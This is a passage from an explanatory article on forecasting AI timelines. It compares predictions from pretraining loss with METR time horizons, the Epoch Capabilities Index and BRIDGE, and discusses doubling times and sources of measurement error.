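Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* also uses sigmoids for the second step, and finds overall scores on MMLU and another broad benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, fairly predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores directly from training budget, without using loss.

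Individual tasks are harder to predict than broad averages. On 66 tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for sigmoid curves fitted to loss, compared with 1.99% for a neural network that also used a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the earlier scores, but the result fits the paper's argument that averaging the loss over all tokens throws away useful information.

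The first step can fail too, especially when it starts from very small models, which are more sensitive than larger ones to training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise. It predicted larger models accurately only when they tried 256.

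### Why scores are less predictable than loss

Part of the difficulty comes from how benchmarks turn probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this conversion step by step for five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option then gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option. Its loss on the correct option is 0.92 in both cases, so a forecaster cannot tell from that loss whether the model will get the question right.

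Schaeffer and colleagues calculated, for each question, how closely models' scores followed their training compute. For example, on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when models were scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer. Only 40% did when that probability was divided by the total probability on all the listed options. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. They argue that this weakening does not average out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer or make no difference.

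This explains well why results on single questions are erratic, but it is a weaker objection to using loss to predict scores on whole benchmarks, since the average scores in Huang and colleagues' data followed compression closely. A forecaster could also avoid the problem by predicting a model's loss on the correct answers instead of its accuracy. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), though, that requires a fixed set of answers and leaves open whether the loss on a task tracks the performance people care about. An agent repairing a large program, for example, can do it in many acceptable ways, and no answer key lists them all.

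Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an existing set of training runs and checked whether performance on each followed a simple curve when plotted against loss. It did for 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to use.

Loss may still matter for the tasks outside the 39%. Where performance jumps suddenly, it may depend closely on loss, but forecasters could not have predicted the jump from the flat part of the curve. Forecasts of average performance across many tasks may be more accurate than the 39% suggests, because some of the irregularities cancel out. But a forecast about a particular ability, such as automating research, can't rely on the average.

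Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two separate projects had used, and found that three behaved differently between them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in the other, which gave models a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project seemed to show no trend only because its models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make these relationships more reliable.

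### The training text changes what a loss means

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, and its abilities depend on its training text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated these effects using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They varied one feature at a time and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

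Model size, context length and the training settings tested made almost no difference to the relationship. Neither did the choice between Llama, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the tokeniser usually had only a small effect, but changing the training text moved the whole curve.

The table shows three Llama models with 417 million parameters each, trained on about 8 billion tokens from different collections. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational value, C4 is general web text, and the version of the Pile used here is a mixture of sources without copyrighted material. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and task loss is the average over five benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

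| Training text | General loss | Task loss | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74, which corresponds to roughly a factor of two in probability. The Pile model has the lowest general loss of the three and still does worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model. More than four-fifths of the difference between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU, while C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag. Educational text seems to have made the model better at exams in particular, and the general loss does not show it. (These are small models, and the table gives losses on the answers, not accuracy.)

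This matters for timelines because developers keep changing their training data. If they learn to select text that teaches more useful skills, models with a given loss will be more capable than they used to be, and a forecast based on the old relationship between loss and ability will predict dates that are too late. The predicted dates would be too early if developers ran short of good text and had to use worse text.

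Even models trained on the same text to the same loss can differ in capability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified text from three artificial sources, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once the models had almost reached that loss, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could use each model's internal representations for a new task. At practically the same loss, larger models improved the classifier's accuracy by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of text.

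They also trained two models of the same size, one normally and one with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for new tasks. On one of these tasks, the normal model reached 49.2% accuracy with a pretraining loss of 3.204, and the other reached 42.3% with a loss of 3.206. A lookup table of the exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but reached only 39.7% accuracy.

Du and colleagues found no such effect of model size, probably because their models were still well above the floor on real text. But the Direct Approach is about models extremely close to the floor, with a reducible loss of around 0.006 in the earlier example. If real text behaves like artificial text, loss is least useful for telling models apart in this range. The result from Liu and colleagues suggests that good imitation is not a reliable guide to how well a model will adapt to other work. It does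 not show that models near the floor would write less convincingly, since the lookup table would imitate its source perfectly.

### Comparing losses between developers

Pretraining loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 per token, for a total error of 500. Another divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 2.4, for a total of 480. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better. Bits per character corrects for this:

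bits per character = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of characters × ln 2)

The first model comes out at 0.72 and the second at 0.69. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use a close relative, bits per byte.

This correction works only if both models are predicting the same text. OpenAI's famous prediction was for private code. Du and colleagues measured loss on a mixture with four parts English to one part Chinese, and Finnveden used the loss on text held back from GPT-3's training. Du and colleagues found that exam and maths scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2, which is also the loss Finnveden gives for a GPT-3 version about the size of GPT-2. These two figures aren't comparable because they come from different texts and tokenisers, so they don't suggest that a model of that size is on the verge of solving maths problems.

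Agreeing on a standard text for measuring loss would help, but the choice of text can change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task called CoQA. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4 text, but measuring it on program code reversed the result. A standard text would also need to be replaced regularly, because models may have seen older text in training. Huang and colleagues collected the newest text they could find for this reason.

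A more basic obstacle is that leading developers rarely publish their models' loss, and outsiders can measure it only with access to the probabilities a model gives to each token. Huang and colleagues therefore used models that anyone can download. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and plotted its loss only on the private code. Du and colleagues could include the first LLaMA models because Meta's paper had figures showing both training loss and benchmark scores, but they found no comparable set of figures in the LLaMA 2 paper.

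Forecasters can get around this by calculating a loss from estimated training compute, but the result, like Pimpale and colleagues' adjusted compute, includes no measurement of the model itself.

### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from post-training or from longer computation on each answer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. But post-training made little difference to GPT-4's exam results in 2023. The versions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions.

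A curve that accurately predicted older models' scores from their loss will therefore underestimate the scores of newer models that gain more after pretraining. Measuring loss again after post-training does not solve this. Post-training teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing arbitrary text, so the model may become worse at predicting web pages while becoming more useful. A forecast based on loss also needs a separate estimate of the gains from post-training and longer computation, which the scaling law for loss cannot provide.

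## How do forecasts from measured capability work?

Forecasts from measured capability use test results from finished AI agents, so they need no separate estimate of the gains after pretraining. The forecaster records each new model's results, fits a trend and extends it. A single benchmark is a poor basis for this because scores stop at 100%, and leading models often approach that within months of the benchmark's release. Two measures largely avoid this ceiling. METR's time horizon measures ability by task length, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

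### From test results to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks that a computer can score:

- 66 are single steps from a software developer's work and take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One of them asks which of four files is a shell script.
- 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. In a 56-minute example, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from sample files.
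- 7 come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each take eight hours.

METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so the lengths reflect only the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable attempts and estimated the length itself.

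Next, each AI agent attempted every task about eight times. METR now uses six runs, and its staff check them for cheating. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeds if the agent reaches a level that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, that level is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

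logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task in minutes. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, equals α for a one-minute task and falls by β each time the task length doubles. Kwa and colleagues use the same curve but write the formula with the time horizon as one of the two fitted numbers.

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 7 of 8 runs on a 15-minute task, 4 of 8 on a two-hour task and 2 of 8 on an eight-hour task. A curve with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 describes these results well, since it gives probabilities of 86%, 51% and 24%. At a success rate of 50% the odds are even and the logit is zero:

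log2(t) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7, so t = 2^7 = 128 minutes

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the logit is ln 4, or 1.39:

log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 4.7, so t is about 26 minutes

The agent therefore has a 50% time horizon of about two hours and an 80% time horizon of less than half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

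Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon much further. The same curve puts this agent's 99% horizon at 38 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What the number means

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could have an eight-hour horizon and never run for more than an hour. Running for days on a problem without solving it would not raise the agent's horizon.

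The 50% is also an average across tasks of that length, so the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent like this fails a two-hour job, running it again may not help, because the job may be one it always fails.

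METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that people can understand only if they remember what they have already tried.

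The hours also depend on the kind of work and on who does it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Any single figure for a model applies to METR's tasks and may not carry over to ordinary jobs.

### A trend that has sped up

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. From 2019 to early 2025 the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend.

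They were more confident in this slope than in the horizon of any one model. If the task set contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long, but the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, also found that doubling times were steadier than the horizons themselves, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

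There were early signs that the seven-month doubling time was too long. OpenAI's o3 was well above the trend line, and the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. On SWE-Bench Verified, with rougher estimates of how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time was about 70 days.

METR then needed harder tasks because most of those that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in a progress report. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). The new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time for models since 2023 was about four months.

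METR published a second extension in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

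The fairly small differences between these doubling times compound. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold at four months and 10-fold at 3.6 months.

The table shows how much the 50% horizon has grown. The values for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
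| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The last rows are much less certain than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it could already do most of the hardest tasks at least some of the time. The values also come from different versions of METR's task set, so the jump between neighbouring rows is not a good measure of how fast capability is growing.

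Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of capability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so developers can easily reward models for correct solutions in post-training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The four-month doubling time may therefore be specific to work that is easy to check, which includes most of METR's tasks.

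### Extrapolating to a month and a year

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target / starting horizon)

The forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the starting horizon, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times the starting horizon, or 7.4 doublings away. The dates below are for a 50% success rate.

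| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3.6 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Either of the newer doubling times moves that date to the first half of 2027, more than a year before that range begins.

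The starting horizon affects the forecast dates less than the doubling time does. With a doubling time of four months, starting from 5.3 hours (the low end of the confidence interval) delays every date by about five months, and starting from 66 hours brings every date forward by about ten. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay the dates by only about 13 months. Forecasters can therefore get some use out of the measure even though its individual values are so uncertain.

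The November result allows only a rough check of these doubling times, because the tasks had changed since February. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would have grown to a 40-hour working week by February 2027 if it doubled every seven months, by early September 2026 if it doubled every four months, and by mid-August 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra had reached about a week by November, which fits the two faster rates.

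All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR defends the exponential curve because, for models up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date). It rejects an S-shaped curve because the data show no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but the absence of a slowdown so far is only weak evidence that none will come. The doubling time has already changed once, from seven months to about four, so a forecast that extended the old line in early 2025 would have underestimated later progress.

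A working year may also be the wrong kind of target. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as fixing one bug, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always consists of pieces that different people can do at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it.

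Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. But she says that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and that how far it will go is unclear. A colleague of hers suggests measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need, which would exclude the part of the work that people can divide among themselves.

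The objection affects the right-hand column of the table. Getting from 80 hours to 2,000 takes 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months at the four-month rate. If Cotra's extreme case were true, much of that time would disappear, because the agents would already have the ability they needed.

### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's method is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to spend hours on every long task. Developers and researchers publish many ordinary benchmark scores, but few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

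Their solution is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts each score from the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope a describes how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty.

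An invented example shows how the method can compare two models that have no test in common:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 and suppose that both slopes are 2, the formula puts Model A at 0.5 and Model B at 1.0. Model B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 1.5, which is 0.5 units above Model B. Model C scored 73% on the hard benchmark, so it must be at 2.0. Because Model B took both benchmarks, we can tell that Model C is 1.5 units better than Model A.

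The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these provide too few links. They did not include release dates or compute figures in the calculation, so a regular trend over time is a finding rather than something they built in.

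One number cannot describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues think their method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model still scores close to zero, because those scores are on the flat part of the curve.

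The index also has no natural units. The predicted scores stay the same if you multiply every capability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten, or if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a test of everyday reasoning called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the public version of the index, so its published values are quite different.

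Fixing the zero and the size of a unit doesn't guarantee that equal steps mean equal improvements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability works like temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. The criticism applies to the time horizon too. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, on METR's tasks, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

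A forecaster can extend the index as a straight line and predict a value of 4.4, but still has to explain what a model at 4.4 could do. Pretraining loss has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues suggest describing progress in terms of familiar models, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about one unit. This helps describe past progress more than future progress, because nobody knows what a model two such steps beyond GPT-5 would be like.

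### Converting the index into hours

Their other suggestion is to translate the index into time horizons. For models that had both values, they fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For o3, with a capability of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes, and METR measured 110. For GPT-5, it gives 181 minutes, about a third more than the 137 METR measured. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so an error of 0.1 in the index changes the result by about 45%.

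Ho and colleagues fitted the line on a random 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Its R² was 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect predictions and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. The same method with a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions), had an R² of 0.75. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models, too few to conclude much.

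Predictions from SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², meaning they were worse than guessing the average, even though the benchmark tests software engineering, as most of METR's tasks do. The main practical argument for combining benchmarks is that the index depends less on any one of them.

The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Multiplying this by 3.69 gives a yearly gain of about 2.03 in the natural log of the time horizon, so the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year and doubles about every four months. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly capability gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months.

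This agrees well with Time Horizon 1.1, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because 3.69 comes from METR's own horizons. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon both rise steadily over time, using a line fitted between them to convert the index's trend will roughly reproduce METR's trend. The new information is that capability across many benchmarks has also risen steadily, including on tests unrelated to software.

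Ho and colleagues extended the trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The formula converts this to a horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, almost a full working year. October 2028 is a few months later than the table's date for a four-month doubling time. The paper gives the horizon as 17 weeks, which is 680 hours at 40 hours a week or about 2,900 around the clock. Neither figure matches the formula at 4.4, though a capability of 4.5 would come close to the larger one. No model in the fit had a horizon anywhere near this long. The line between capability and log time may well be straight from seconds to a few hours but bend at longer horizons.

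Forecasters nevertheless use this kind of conversion for models that METR has not measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) describes one version that puts the best 80% time horizon on September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours. Naam argues that such figures are far too high for real research work. METR now also has its own index, MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues published alongside the longer tasks in November 2026.

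### Inferring human times from model results

The conversion above predicts one horizon per model. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual tasks to estimate, without timing anyone, how long each task would take a person.

They started with a table showing which models had solved which tasks, with about half of the entries filled in. From this they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch index. The table included METR's tasks, for which they knew how long people took. For these tasks, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. One more unit of difficulty meant a task took people about 2.26 times as long.

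This line lets them estimate human times for any other task in the table. If a new task is two units harder for models than one that takes people an hour, it should take people about five hours. They tried this on SWE-Bench Verified, Cybench, a set of machine learning competitions, and GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Using the estimated times, they found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months.

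That is close to METR's original seven months. The result is only partly independent of METR's, though Liu and colleagues describe it as an independent reproduction. They use METR's human completion times to set the scale, and their argument for a linear relationship between difficulty and log time starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The approach also assumes that tasks that are harder for AI take people longer. A person might need only a minute for a task that involves reading a small diagram, but if most models fail it, BRIDGE would count it as hours of work.

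The method is least useful for the hardest tasks, where forecasters need it most. If every model fails at a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. For this reason, Liu and colleagues dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. BRIDGE can therefore remove the need to time people on tasks that AI can already do at least occasionally, but someone still has to find out how long people take on the others.

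## How accurate are the capability measurements themselves?

Time horizons avoid the uncertain step from loss to ability, but they are much noisier than loss. If a developer measures loss on ten million tokens, and the loss on a single token typically differs from the average by about 3, chance shifts the measured loss by only about 0.001, or a little more because neighbouring tokens are related. Until November 2026, METR estimated time horizons from just 228 tasks, of which it counted 31 that take people eight hours or longer.

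If an agent's true success rate on tasks of some length is 50% and METR tests it on 31 of them, its score could easily be 18 percentage points too high or too low. If the logit of its success rate falls by 0.6 each time task length doubles, as in the earlier invented example, an error of that size would make the estimated time horizon more than double or less than half its true value.

Repeating the tasks doesn't make the measurements much more accurate. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. If repeated runs were independent, an AI should have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempted. The actual figure was 83%, so eight runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

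### How a few tasks can change a horizon

In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. METR considers this more important than any choice in the analysis. Most of the reasonable alternative assumptions it tried shortened recent models' 50% horizons. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was the most sensitive to these assumptions.

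| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model better results counterintuitively shortens its 50% horizon, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit short and long tasks separately. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

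The same limitation affects the 80% horizon more generally. In a separate note, METR (2026) explains that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it rarely solves. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the close match between their original doubling times is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the total, takes almost five hours off Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Nearly all of that difference comes from the five RE-Bench machine learning problems in the set, all of which are public. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in a quarter of its runs and Opus 4.6 in every run. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at optimisation problems.

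### Errors in the human times

METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It checked the accuracy of timings and estimates using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an estimate and a timing. It found that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the true task length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

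Random errors of this kind partly cancel out in the middle of the range, but not at the top. Many of the longest recorded task times are probably too high, which makes the best models' horizons too long. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25 to 40% with the standard curve, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

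METR got a smaller correction from a simpler check. When it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. Grossly exaggerated task lengths therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis in November 2026, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If the people METR timed were all faster than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and timing the same people on more tasks would not reveal the error.

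### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

ErnestScribbler's doubling times nevertheless barely changed, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. In a hypothetical example, the best horizon rises from 7.5 minutes to 16 hours over 28 months, which is seven doublings, or one every four months. If both values should be 2.3 times higher, the horizon rose from about 17 minutes to about 37 hours, which is still seven doublings.

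An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long and short tasks differently. ErnestScribbler identified one such bias, that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test it without more data from METR. Even if METR assigned people at random, weaker participants would be more likely to fail the hard tasks, and METR leaves failed attempts out of the average. Long tasks would then look shorter than they would be for the people timed on short tasks.

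If this bias halved the final horizon in the example, the true value would be 32 hours. Progress would then be faster than it appears, with eight doublings, one every 3.5 months. The noise in the human times has the opposite effect because it makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. Reducing the final horizon by 36%, as METR's correction did for Opus 4.6, leaves about 6.4 doublings, one every 4.4 months. Over the 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's horizon to a working year, the difference between these two doubling times is about seven months, a modest error for a timeline forecast.

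The choice of curve relating success to task length also has little effect on the trend. Many different curves still produce exponential growth in the horizon, according to a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong.

But a reliable estimate of past growth doesn't settle how growth will continue. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January 2026 version of METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR's case for an exponential covered only AI models up to March 2025, so it can't settle which forecast is right.

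### Equal multiples are not equal gains

A constant doubling time also suggests that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR's standard curve builds this in by assuming that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount whenever human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve:

logit p = α − β f(log2(t))

As in METR's formula, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The new function, f, converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty, and it is the same for every AI. It can never fall as tasks get longer, but otherwise the data determine its shape. The preferred version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

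The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only a little harder for AI than a 2-minute task. When an AI's ability reaches the flat part of the curve, a small improvement can make its horizon much longer.

For example, suppose that difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of human time outside the flat region and by 0.2 units inside it, and that β is 0.6. The table compares three AIs, each with a horizon ten times as long as the previous one's.

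| 50% time horizon | Gain in difficulty it can handle | Success rate on a one-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | – | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 units | 35% |
| 5 hours | 3.3 units | 80% |

The two steps would be the same height on METR's chart, but the second is five times as large when measured by difficulty. The first AI's time horizon rose tenfold, but it improved only slightly at one-hour work.

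Nguyen and Fithian checked their method on task families left out of the fit. On average, the method predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so the flat region is not a reason to doubt the most recent horizons.

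They also found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well even where it tracks task length less accurately. But predicting when AI will complete year-long projects requires task length, and nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours. Another flat region there would make horizons rise very quickly, and a steep one would slow their rise.

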